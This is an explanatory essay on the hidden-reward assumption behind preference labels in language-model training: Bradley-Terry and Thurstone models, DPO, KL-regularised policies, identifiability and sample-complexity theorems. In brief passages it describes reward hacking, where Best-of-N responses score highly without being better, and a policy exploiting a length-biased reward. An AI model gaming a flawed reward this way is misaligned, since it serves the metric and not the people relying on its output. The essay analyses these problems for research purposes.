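# Latent reward functions as a model of preference labels from human annotators, reward models and LLM judges

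## What it means to assume a hidden reward behind preference labels

A large language model takes a text prompt and produces a text response. Its developers want good responses, but nobody has a formula for what makes a response good, so the developers collect comparisons. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a labeller judged better. Comparisons are easier to get than scores because most people can say which of two explanations of photosynthesis they prefer, but far fewer could give each a mark out of a hundred that they would still agree with a week later.

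The labeller may be a human annotator, who reads both responses and picks one. It may be a reward model, a neural network that gives one number to a prompt and response, and the response with the higher number is labelled as preferred. Or it may be an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or score responses.

Much of the theory of learning from preference labels treats human annotators, reward models and LLM judges alike. It assumes that an unobserved function, the latent reward r*, assigns a number to each response to a prompt, and that the labels come from comparing these numbers. Whether r* corresponds to anything real is a separate question from whether it is useful to assume it, though the two are easy to confuse.

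### From labels to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure, built for Atari games and simulated robots, that developers of language models later adopted. A policy, the network that chooses actions, acts in the game. People watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and mark the clip they prefer. A second network learns to predict those marks by assigning a reward to each moment of play. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the predicted reward, and the loop continues as new comparisons come in.

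With a language model, responses replace clips and the second network is the reward model. The function it computes after training is the learned reward, which may or may not resemble r*. The labels affect the policy only through this learned reward, so any error in the fit passes into the policy. A trained reward model can also serve as a labeller for new pairs.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy directly on the labels without a separate reward model, but they still assume a hidden reward. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) classify these methods as reward learning because they, too, represent preferences by a reward.

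### The noiseless form and the Bradley-Terry form

In its noiseless form, the assumption is that the labeller chooses response A over response B whenever r*(A) is greater than r*(B). This implies that preferences are transitive, so a labeller who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the labeller preferred C to A instead, r*(A) would have to exceed r*(B), r*(B) exceed r*(C), and r*(C) exceed r*(A), which is impossible.

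Assuming a hidden reward behind the labels doesn't determine how large the rewards are. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same labels as rewards of 300, 2 and 1, because the labels depend only on the order of the rewards.

The Bradley-Terry model gives the sizes a meaning by letting the labeller err. The chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r*(A) − r*(B)))

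Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller choosing between two responses with equal rewards picks each one 50% of the time. If the rewards differ by 1, the labeller picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. The model requires more than a consistent ranking. If a labeller prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the two gaps of 1 add up, so the labeller must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the labeller preferred A to C only 75% of the time, the preferences would still fit the ranking A, B, C, but they wouldn't fit the model.

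The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, notes that the zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. A reward of 4 for a poem written for one prompt and 2 for a proof written for another does not mean that the poem is the better piece of work.

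The noiseless form is a limiting case of the noisy one. Multiplying the rewards by a constant β, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a rationality parameter, sets the amount of noise. With a reward gap of 1, the probability that the label favors the option with the higher reward is 50% when β is zero, 73% when β is 1 and over 99% when β is 5. As β grows without limit, the noise disappears.

### From handwriting specimens to language models

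The idea began in psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), L. L. Thurstone considered an observer who compares specimens of handwriting for excellence. Each specimen produces a reaction in the observer that varies from one occasion to the next, and the observer reports whichever specimen produced the higher reaction on that occasion. The psychologist can work out how far apart two specimens lie on a scale of excellence from how often one beats the other, even though excellence can't be measured physically.

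Thurstone called the reaction a "discriminal process" and told readers they could think of it as psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, since the law did not depend on which it was. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, from the same year, he added that a point on the scale is not itself a magnitude, so no specimen can be said to be twice as good as another. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he observed that the law provides no objective test of whether any single judgment is correct, because it uses only the proportions of similar judgments.

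In the model Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of both items' strengths. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Taking the logarithm of the strength as the reward gives the logistic formula above. This model and Thurstone's are both random utility models, in which the chosen option is the one with the higher total of fixed score and random noise, but they assume differently shaped noise distributions.

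R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice. He proposed that picking x out of three options should have the same probability as first narrowing the three to x and y, then picking x from the pair. It follows that the odds of x against y do not depend on the other options. A well-known weakness of the axiom is how it treats near-duplicates. If a labeller is indifferent between responses A and B, and someone adds a near copy of A, the axiom gives each of the three a one-third chance, although the labeller would more plausibly still pick B half the time.

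When the model moved into economics, the noise came to represent differences between people. Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce to build models of choices between discrete alternatives, with the probabilities coming from a distribution of tastes across the population. His consumers can each be consistent in their choices, whereas Thurstone modeled an observer whose judgments vary. A 73% preference for A can come from one annotator who picks A on 73 days out of 100, or from 100 annotators of whom 73 always pick A and 27 never do. The formula gives a reward gap of 1 in both cases.

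Christiano and colleagues used both forms of the assumption, for different purposes. To evaluate their method, they defined preferences as "generated by" a reward function if a person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. This is the noiseless form, and it is exactly true in their experiments where a program that reads the game's real score stands in for the human. To fit the reward, they switched to Bradley-Terry. They wrote that the learned reward can predict preferences if one views it as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". The "if" presents the latent factor as a way of viewing the fitted function and leaves open whether the human has one.

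Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of an error shrinks towards zero as the reward gap grows, but people misclick and lose concentration however obvious the right answer is. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" therefore assumes a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Random answers split evenly between the two clips, so the chance of preferring the better clip can never exceed 95%. At a reward gap of 3, that chance is about 91%, compared with 95% under plain Bradley-Terry.

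In the same experiment, people could mark one clip as better, mark the two as equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The experiment recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs that people could not compare. A reward function cannot represent two clips as incomparable, because it gives each clip a number, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. Leaving those pairs out removed the evidence of incomparability before the fitting began.

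Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give the most explicit recent statement of this assumption in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. Best-of-N means drawing N responses to a prompt and taking the one the labeller judges best. They note that, in practice, pipelines may use human annotators, reward models or LLM judges to choose the best response. They replace all three with a single unobserved reward, r*, and an oracle that always identifies the response with the highest r*. They call this a "clean theoretical abstraction" and use it to prove what reward results from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such data.

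A few months earlier, the same three authors had objected in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) that standard analyses assume true scores, although comparisons come from people and AI systems whose judgments need not arise from any score. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the later one is about what follows if r* exists, while the earlier one is about what a dataset contains whether or not r* exists. But together they show that people who know the assumption is doubtful still find it hard to do without.

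### Four claims in one symbol

Writing r* commits an author to less than it seems to, or to more, depending on which of these claims goes with it:

1. The labels follow a consistent order.
2. Departures from that order follow a known noise law, such as Bradley-Terry.
3. One function serves all labellers on all occasions.
4. r* is what a policy ought to maximise.

The noiseless setting of the Best-of-N paper assumes the consistent order and the single function, and sets the noise to zero. It does not depend on the claim about what ought to be maximised, but the paper also calls r* a "ground-truth reward", which readers could take as an endorsement of that claim. The claim does not follow from any of the others, as three cases show.

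If a tired annotator always picks the longer response, the labels follow a consistent order with no cycles. The noiseless form describes every label perfectly when r* is the number of words. A policy that maximises this r* will produce long, rambling responses.

A theorem in the earlier paper by Pukdee and colleagues implies that the noise law can hold even when nobody has judged the responses. Suppose a developer builds preference data by taking each winning response from a strong model and, independently, each losing response from a weak one. The Bradley-Terry model then holds exactly, and the reward of a response is the logarithm of the strong model's probability of writing it divided by the weak model's. Say the strong model writes response A with probability 4 in 1,000 and the weak model with probability 1 in 1,000, while both write response B with probability 1 in 1,000. When the dataset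 pairs A with B, A wins 80% of the time, which matches the formula for a reward gap of 1.39. If the strong model writes A more often only because it tends to open with a compliment, the reward gap reflects that habit, even though the noise law holds exactly.

A developer can guarantee that all the labels come from a single reward function by having one fixed reward model label the entire dataset. The model then gives a particular response to a particular prompt the same score every time. But its highest scores can still be a poor guide to quality. Pukdee and colleagues, summarising earlier work on Best-of-N sampling, report that very large values of N can make the chosen responses worse because of reward hacking, in which responses score highly without being any better.

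Labels can provide evidence against the first three claims. A cycle of strict preferences contradicts the order, win rates that don't add up across pairs contradict the noise law, and stable disagreement between labellers contradicts the single function. Labels can't settle whether r* deserves to be maximised because, as Thurstone pointed out, a model of comparative judgment does not define a correct judgment. That evidence has to come from outside the labels, such as from checking whether the preferred answer to a factual question was true.

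### A summary of choices or a quantity in the mind

Someone who accepts the first three claims can still understand r* either as a convenient summary of the labeller's choices or as a quantity that exists in the labeller and causes those choices.

The summary reading requires very little. If a labeller ranks a finite set of responses consistently and without ties, we can define the reward of each response as the number of others it beats. For three responses this gives 2, 1 and 0, and the labels now agree with a reward function, though we have learned nothing about the labeller's mind. Economists have more general versions of this construction, called representation theorems, which show that any preferences obeying certain axioms can be written as a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that machine learning tends to reverse these theorems. Reinforcement learning from human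 feedback starts from a function and treats the preferences as its output, instead of starting from preferences and constructing a function to represent them.

Economists have long disagreed about which attitude is right. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism, the view that preferences are as real as electrons, against behaviourism, the view that they only redescribe patterns of behaviour. They argue that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it, just as palaeobiology is about ancient life even though its evidence is fossils, and that the available evidence tends to grow. A science of choice need not ignore what people say about their reasons.

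Johanna Thoma defends the more modest course in her *Reply to Hausman* (2023). She suggests first ascribing preferences that capture the choices, and only then asking which mental states explain the pattern. She worries that when the options are described at the level of detail that makes someone's choices consistent, it may not make sense to look for mental states at that level.

Suppose an annotator favours whichever response appears first on the screen. Their labels don't rank the responses consistently, because swapping the order changes which one they prefer. But if "A, shown first" and "A, shown second" count as different options, a reward function fits the labels again. That function summarises the annotator's choices and may help predict them, but it is an implausible description of what the annotator values, and no one would train a policy on it.

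The stronger reading is true of reward models, which compute a number for each response that anyone with access to the network can inspect. An LLM judge comparing two responses side by side receives both texts at once and does not have to form a separate value for each. Economists have argued over whether the stronger reading is true of humans.

People's choices shift with circumstances that ought not to matter. Many behavioural economists treated these shifts as errors around a hidden set of "true" preferences, which an adviser or government could try to reconstruct. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology offers no reason to believe such an agent exists. In a 1990 experiment they cite, students put a value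 on a coffee mug. The median was $7.12 among those who already had the mug and could sell it back, and $3.12 among those who could choose between the mug and money. Students in both groups could leave with either the mug or money, so the difference looks irrational, but it is unclear which figure is the mistake.

A person who reasoned without error might still have no fixed preference. To test this, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control but is otherwise exactly like an ordinary man named Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. They argue that SuperReasoner might do the same. If all the reasons taken together leave open whether cake or fruit is better, he makes no error in reasoning by following his inclination, which is the same as Joe's.

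The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose views the paper had criticised, replied that we can infer a person's preferences without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares in general about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, these ordinary facts are enough to infer that he prefers fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond by adding details to the example. Joe also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted going without it. They argue that calling one of these the real Joe assumes what Hausman set out to show. They also make a point directly relevant to labelling, which is that people rank some kinds of options systematically differently when they choose between two than when they value each separately, and neither method is obviously the biased one.

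Hausman's reply works when a person's settled concerns agree, but it isn't guaranteed to work in general. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one of these labels restores a consistent order. The three possible reversals give three different orders, with A, B or C on top, so "the preferences she would have if she were consistent" does not pick out a single r*.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When households buy the same electricity from competing suppliers, nobody doubts that they would rather pay less, so someone who picks a more expensive tariff out of confusion has made a mistake. The price ranks the options independently of the chooser's judgment. A label that favours a wrong answer in arithmetic is a mistake in the same sense, but a label that favours one competent sonnet over another is closer to the choice between the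 cake and the fruit, where no independent standard ranks the options.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply a related objection to machine learning. People weigh options by several values at once, and sometimes those values do not convert into one another. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at serious risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. One option may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the other. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would have to settle the choice, and for many people it would not. A single number for each option cannot represent this relation, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences.

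An approximation may still be enough, and the paper largely agrees. A reward function is compact and gives guidance on new cases, where a list of comparisons would give almost none. In narrow settings, such as buying groceries or solving mathematics homework, people readily trade one value against another, such as correctness against length, and the paper accepts that learning a scalar reward is reasonable there. It rejects applying such a reward more broadly, because annotators usually answer a limited question, such as how well a response follows its instructions, and a reward fitted to their answers represents that kind of goodness in that context.

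*From Approximation to Emergence* reaches much the same conclusion from a mathematical perspective, describing the Bradley-Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". On this view, the reward represents whatever the labeller responded to in the dataset's pairs. If every losing response was obviously bad, the reward may have captured little beyond format or the habit of refusing, and its values for subtler cases are extrapolated.

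## Theorems that take the hidden reward as given

If r* exists and the Bradley-Terry model describes every label exactly, one can prove how well a developer can estimate r* from labels and how good a policy trained on that estimate will be. These proofs use the assumption at particular steps, some of which need only part of it.

### Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood

Write σ for the logistic function, so that response A beats response B with probability σ(r*(A) − r*(B)). A developer with a set of labelled pairs looks for the reward function r that makes the observed labels most probable. This means maximising the log-likelihood, a sum over all the pairs in which x is the prompt:

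L(r) = Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

Suppose labellers compare A with B 100 times and A wins 73 times. If d is A's reward minus B's, the log-likelihood is 73 log σ(d) + 27 log σ(−d). It peaks where σ(d) equals the observed win rate, 0.73, so the fitted reward gap is d = log(73/27), or about 0.99.

The same holds for many pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that with unlimited data, the average loss is the randomness of the labels, which no fit can remove, plus the KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities, which is zero when r equals r*. So r* is among the best fits whenever the network can represent it.

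For r* to be the only best fit, chains of comparisons must also link all the responses. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other, no number of labels will determine how A's reward compares with C's. The usual proofs also require independent labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence among the model's assumptions and describes it as the absence of annotator effects.

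Even under these conditions, the constant for each prompt remains arbitrary, because the likelihood contains only reward gaps. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so two reward functions that predict the same win rate for every pair must have the same gaps and can differ only by a constant per prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call such functions equivalent. Researchers pick one function from each equivalent set by convention, for instance by shifting the rewards for each prompt to average zero.

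### Noise as the source of spacing

If the labeller never errs and A beats B in all 100 comparisons, the log-likelihood is 100 log σ(d), which is −4.86 at a gap of 3, −0.67 at a gap of 5 and −0.005 at a gap of 10. It rises towards zero without reaching it, so no finite gap is best and an unrestricted fit pushes d to infinity. In practice, the gap depends on when training stops or how heavily the developer penalises large parameters, and not on how much better the labeller thinks A is.

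Errors supply the missing information, because under Bradley-Terry each win rate corresponds to exactly one reward gap. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that comparisons with logistic noise determine the reward more tightly than noiseless comparisons do. They add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on having enough repeated comparisons to know each win rate exactly.

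The inferred spacing between rewards depends on the assumed noise distribution. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry model by supposing that each annotator adds a personal bias to a shared score and picks the response with the higher total, and that the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. If the differences follow a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model. Win rates of 73% and 95% imply score gaps of 1 and 3 in the logistic case, a ratio of 3, but about 0.62 and 1.67 in the normal case, a ratio of 2.7. Win rates for these two pairs alone are not enough to determine which distribution is right.

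That looks like a small discrepancy, but it can change which action is best. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, construct three outcomes in which the first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 80% of the time, and the first beats the third 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve fits these rates with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A second curve, made of straight segments, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. An agent must now choose between the second outcome for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of the first outcome and a 39% chance of the third. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of the first outcome exceeds 62.1% under the logistic rewards, but only 60% under the others, so the two sets of rewards recommend different actions. (The paper prints the 61% and 39% the other way round, which would make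 the certain outcome best under both.)

The problem is worse with noiseless labels. If outcome A always beats B and B always beats C, rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the labels perfectly, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. A fifty-fifty gamble between A and C is worse than getting B for certain under the first set of rewards, but better under the second.

To pick the highest-scoring response from a batch, a developer needs only the order of the rewards. Sun and colleagues make this point to motivate an alternative to Bradley-Terry. The spacing between rewards also matters when the developer trains a policy that spreads its probability over several responses.

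### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers rarely train a policy to maximise the learned reward alone. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

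J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes response y, π_ref is the reference policy, and λ (β in most papers) is the weight on the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference policy.

A short rearrangement gives the best policy. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/λ)))

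The terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/λ) do not add up to 1 across responses, so call their total Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

Now π* is a probability distribution, and J(π) equals λ log Z minus λ times the KL divergence of π from π*. Since λ log Z does not depend on the policy and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, π* is the best policy. The derivation works for any reward function and does not use Bradley-Terry.

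Suppose a reference policy writes A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and λ = 0.5. If B's reward is set to 0, A's weight is 0.2 × e², or about 1.48, and B's is 0.8, so the best policy writes A 65% of the time. Adding 5 to both rewards would multiply both weights by the same factor, so the undetermined constant doesn't affect the best policy. The size of the gap does affect it, even when the order of the responses stays the same. With a gap of 2, the best policy would write A 93% of the time.

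Maximising expected reward can also favour a different policy from maximising the chance of winning a comparison, even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) has an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. Suppose a constraint allows the policy to use the first two responses only in a ratio of two to one. That mixture has an expected reward of 0.73, against 0.69 for always writing the third response, but the third response beats the mixture in 50.5% of comparisons. The mixture's average is higher because the second response has a very high reward, but raising a response's reward adds little to its chance of winning once that chance is already high.

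### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for π* to skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues first solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x)

This still holds for any reward function, but is not yet usable because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write to the prompt.

Bradley-Terry enters at the next step. Under that model the probability of a label depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

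P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ log(π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − λ log(π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)))

The right-hand side contains only policies. Replacing π* with the policy being trained and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO training objective.

This holds in the example. The best policy writes A 65% of the time, compared with 20% for the reference policy, a ratio of 3.24. It writes B 35% of the time, compared with 80%, a ratio of 0.44. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 2, and multiplying by λ = 0.5 gives a reward gap of 1, which corresponds to the labels' 73% win rate. So running DPO on labels that favour A 73% of the time produces a policy that writes A 65% of the time, rather than one that matches the win rate.

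Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, every family of equivalent reward functions has a member that can be written in terms of a policy. Subtracting λ log Z(x) from any reward function in the family gives this member. DPO therefore fits a Bradley-Terry reward, which it computes from the policy's own probabilities instead of using a separate reward model.

DPO also inherits the problem with noiseless labels. If A always beats B, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, and DPO can widen the gap without limit only by driving the probability of B to zero. It does this for any value of λ, so the penalty no longer restrains the policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) attributes this objection to the work that introduced IPO, a method whose loss sets a finite target for the gap.

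The problem can arise even though human labels are noisy. Sun and colleagues note that each response in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison. A pair with a single label looks noiseless, with a win rate of 100%. The noise becomes visible only if the model treats similar pairs alike, so that a surprising label on one pair can offset the labels on others.

### Ambiguities that leave the best policy unchanged

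An undetermined part of the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the labels leads to the same policy. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. They work out which changes to a reward would not affect a given kind of data, and which would not affect the result of a given use of the reward. The data are good enough for that use if every change in the first set is also in the second.

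When the task is a single response to a prompt, comparisons can't detect a constant added to the reward of every response to that prompt, and the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Tasks with many steps allow another change, called potential shaping. It assigns each state a number Φ and adds to each step's reward the discounted Φ of the state the agent enters, minus the Φ of the state it leaves. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, so the total changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state, and no policy gains on another. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete runs, when the comparisons have logistic noise, determine the reward up to a shaping of this kind and arbitrary changes to the reward of steps that no run can reach. Neither change affects which policy is best. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the runs' total rewards,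 which in general isn't enough to find the best policy, because when outcomes are partly random the best policy can also depend on how far apart those totals are.

The result holds for a fixed environment. A step that was unreachable when the labels were collected may be reachable after deployment, and its learned reward could be anything.

### Guarantees with a limited number of labels

Zhu and colleagues ask how close the fit comes to r* with only n labels. They assume that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, such as the output of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. The error in the fitted weights then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many labels. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) finds that the error in predicted label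 probabilities depends on n in a similar way, in a broader model that includes Bradley-Terry as a special case.

However, the measure of error in this result gives little weight to features that the comparisons rarely test. The overall error can therefore be small even when one weight is far off, and a policy that picks the response with the highest learned reward may pick one whose reward depends on that weight. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen, using an example with four responses and three features whose true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

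| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature, so the single comparison between responses 2 and 3 is the only evidence about the first feature. Response 2 has a reward 1 lower than response 3, but under Bradley-Terry it wins 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and the policy chooses response 1 or 2 instead of response 4, which has a reward at least 1 higher. Larger datasets don't help, because all the extra labels compare responses 1 and 2. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n greater than 1, even though the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

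The developer can fix this by being pessimistic. Instead of using the single best fit, the developer keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the labels, scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of them gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. Responses 1 and 2 score badly because their rewards depend on a weight that could be almost anything. Response 4 depends only on the second weight, which the data determine well. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The method can find response 4, which no labeller ever saw, because the linear assumption transfers what the labels show about responses 1 and 2 to a response that shares a feature with them.

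This kind of pessimism is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalising departures from the reference policy has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) replaces the KL-only penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, to guard against over-optimising a flawed reward. Its guarantee also assumes that the true label probabilities follow Bradley-Terry.

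### From linear rewards to neural networks

Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but part of the extended bound does not shrink as the number of labels grows. Sun and colleagues prove convergence for a neural network that computes a reward from an embedding, a fixed numerical summary of the prompt and response.

Estimating a separate score for each of N items takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Public leaderboards of language models easily exceed this. The paper cites one that ranks 130 models from over 1.7 million comparisons. A reward-modelling dataset with N responses has only about N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate a separate score for each response. The network gets around this by giving similar rewards to responses with similar embeddings, so each label also carries information about responses similar to the ones compared.

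Under this arrangement, if r* is a smooth function of the embedding and training gets close to the best fit the network could achieve, the learned gaps converge to the true gaps over a large part of the embedding space. Nobody can guarantee the training condition in practice. The bound on the prediction error also shrinks very slowly when the embedding has many dimensions. Apart from logarithmic factors, it falls as n to the power −s/(s + d), where n is the number of labels, s reflects smoothness and d is the number of dimensions. With s = 4 and d = 4, a hundred times as many labels cut the bound to a tenth. With s = 4 and d = 4,096, they cut it by less than half a percent. Real rewards may be far simpler than the worst case that the bound covers, but learning would then be feasible because of that simplicity, which the theorem does not establish.

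In all of these analyses, large reward gaps take many more labels to measure than small ones. Distinguishing a gap of 0 from a gap of 1 takes a few dozen labels, because the win rates are 50% and 73%. Distinguishing a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 takes thousands, because the win rates are 99.3% and 99.8%. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between responses fairly close in reward.

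### Turning preferences back into rewards

Wang and colleagues ask whether learning from preferences is any harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent observes its reward. They build an interface between the labeller and an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the labels so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new run, the interface checks whether these functions give roughly the same difference in reward between that run and a fixed baseline run. If they do, it returns that difference without querying the labeller. Otherwise, the labeller compares the two runs many times, and the interface estimates the difference from the win rate and discards the functions that do not fit.

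The algorithm then needs no more experience of its environment than it would with observed rewards. The number of labels depends on how complicated the reward might be and how much error the algorithm can tolerate, but not on how long it trains. The paper therefore concludes that learning from preferences may be no harder than learning from observed rewards.

For the result to hold, the developer must know the curve that links gaps to win rates, as the example with the 61% gamble showed, and must have a class of functions that contains r*. The curve must also never become too flat, because the label bound contains a factor of one over the square of its lowest slope. For the logistic curve, this factor is about 26 if gaps never exceed 1, and almost 500 million if they can reach 10. Wang and colleagues list this dependence on the slope as an open problem and conjecture that a finer analysis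 would reduce it.

A less technical difficulty is that the interface treats a labeller's repeated answers to the same question as independent draws, but a person who has just chosen A over B will probably remember doing so. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rankings. In theory, a labeller who ranks many items at once could save queries by ranking several copies of the same two runs, but they think a human evaluator is unlikely to rank the copies independently.

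### Conditional results and their premise

All of these theorems assume that r* exists and that the noise law is right. They are still useful: the four-response example shows, without an experiment, that a correct model and a large dataset are not enough. But proofs of this kind cannot establish their own premises. Skalse and colleagues state that their results assume the data come from the process the learning algorithm assumes, and that this is unlikely to hold perfectly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the existence of r* as a formal assumption, then immediately describes ways in which people violate it, such as cyclic preferences.

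The usual datasets make it hard to detect violations of the hidden-reward assumption. If each response appears in only one pair, a reward function that gives every winner 1 and every loser 0 agrees with all the labels, whatever process produced them. Such data can't contain cycles or mutually inconsistent win rates. A network with shared parameters might fit the data badly, but that could equally mean the network is too small. A direct test needs repeated labels on overlapping pairs, such as A with B, B with C and A with C. Without one, a developer can fit a Bradley-Terry reward to labels that don't have Bradley-Terry structure, and as Pukdee and colleagues observe, it is then unclear whether the fit recovers the preferences in the data.

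## Theorems on what fitting a reward recovers from comparison data

In their February 2026 paper, Pukdee and colleagues study what a fitted reward represents without assuming that a hidden reward r* produced the labels. They start from the dataset itself.

### The preferences in a dataset

For a given prompt, let P(A, B) be the share of the data in which A is the winner and B the loser. When the dataset pairs A with B, the chance that A is the winner is

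ω(A beats B) = P(A, B) / (P(A, B) + P(B, A))

For instance, if A wins 30 of its 40 comparisons with B, ω is 75%. Pukdee and colleagues call the full set of these numbers the conditional preference distribution. Every dataset, even one that nobody labelled, has such a distribution, and the numbers for different pairs need not be consistent with each other.

A Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce them all exactly only if they fit together in one particular way. Each response must have a positive number h such that, for every pair in the data,

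P(A, B) / P(B, A) = h(A) / h(B)

The left-hand side is the odds of A beating B. Under Bradley-Terry, these odds equal e^(r(A) − r(B)) = e^(r(A)) / e^(r(B)), so h = e^r meets the condition. Conversely, if such an h exists, then r = log h gives the right odds for every pair.

One way to test the condition is to multiply odds around a loop of comparisons. The odds of A against B, times those of B against C, times those of C against A, must equal 1, because every h cancels. The earlier labeller prefers A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time and A to C only 75% of the time. The first two odds are 2.7 each and the third is 1/3, so the product is 2.4 and no reward fits. If the comparisons contain no loops, the condition holds for any win rates strictly between 0% and 100%, so data in which each response appears in only one pair cannot reveal a violation.

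### Winners and losers drawn separately

The dataset described earlier, with winners from a strong model and losers from a weak one, meets the condition because of how it was built. Let p+ be the distribution of winners and p− the distribution of losers. If the developer draws the two independently, P(A, B) is p+(A) times p−(B), and the ratio of the two orderings is

P(A, B) / P(B, A) = [p+(A) / p−(A)] / [p+(B) / p−(B)]

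The right-hand side has one term per response, so h is p+/p− and the reward is log(p+/p−).

Pukdee and colleagues also prove conversely that the win rates of any Bradley-Terry dataset can be matched by a second dataset whose winners and losers are drawn independently. The losers can come from any distribution μ that covers all the responses, and the winners then come from a distribution proportional to μ e^r. The winners' distribution is also the optimal policy for r under a KL penalty with weight λ = 1 and reference policy μ. Bradley-Terry win rates are therefore the ones a developer would get by drawing winners from that optimised policy and losers from its reference policy.

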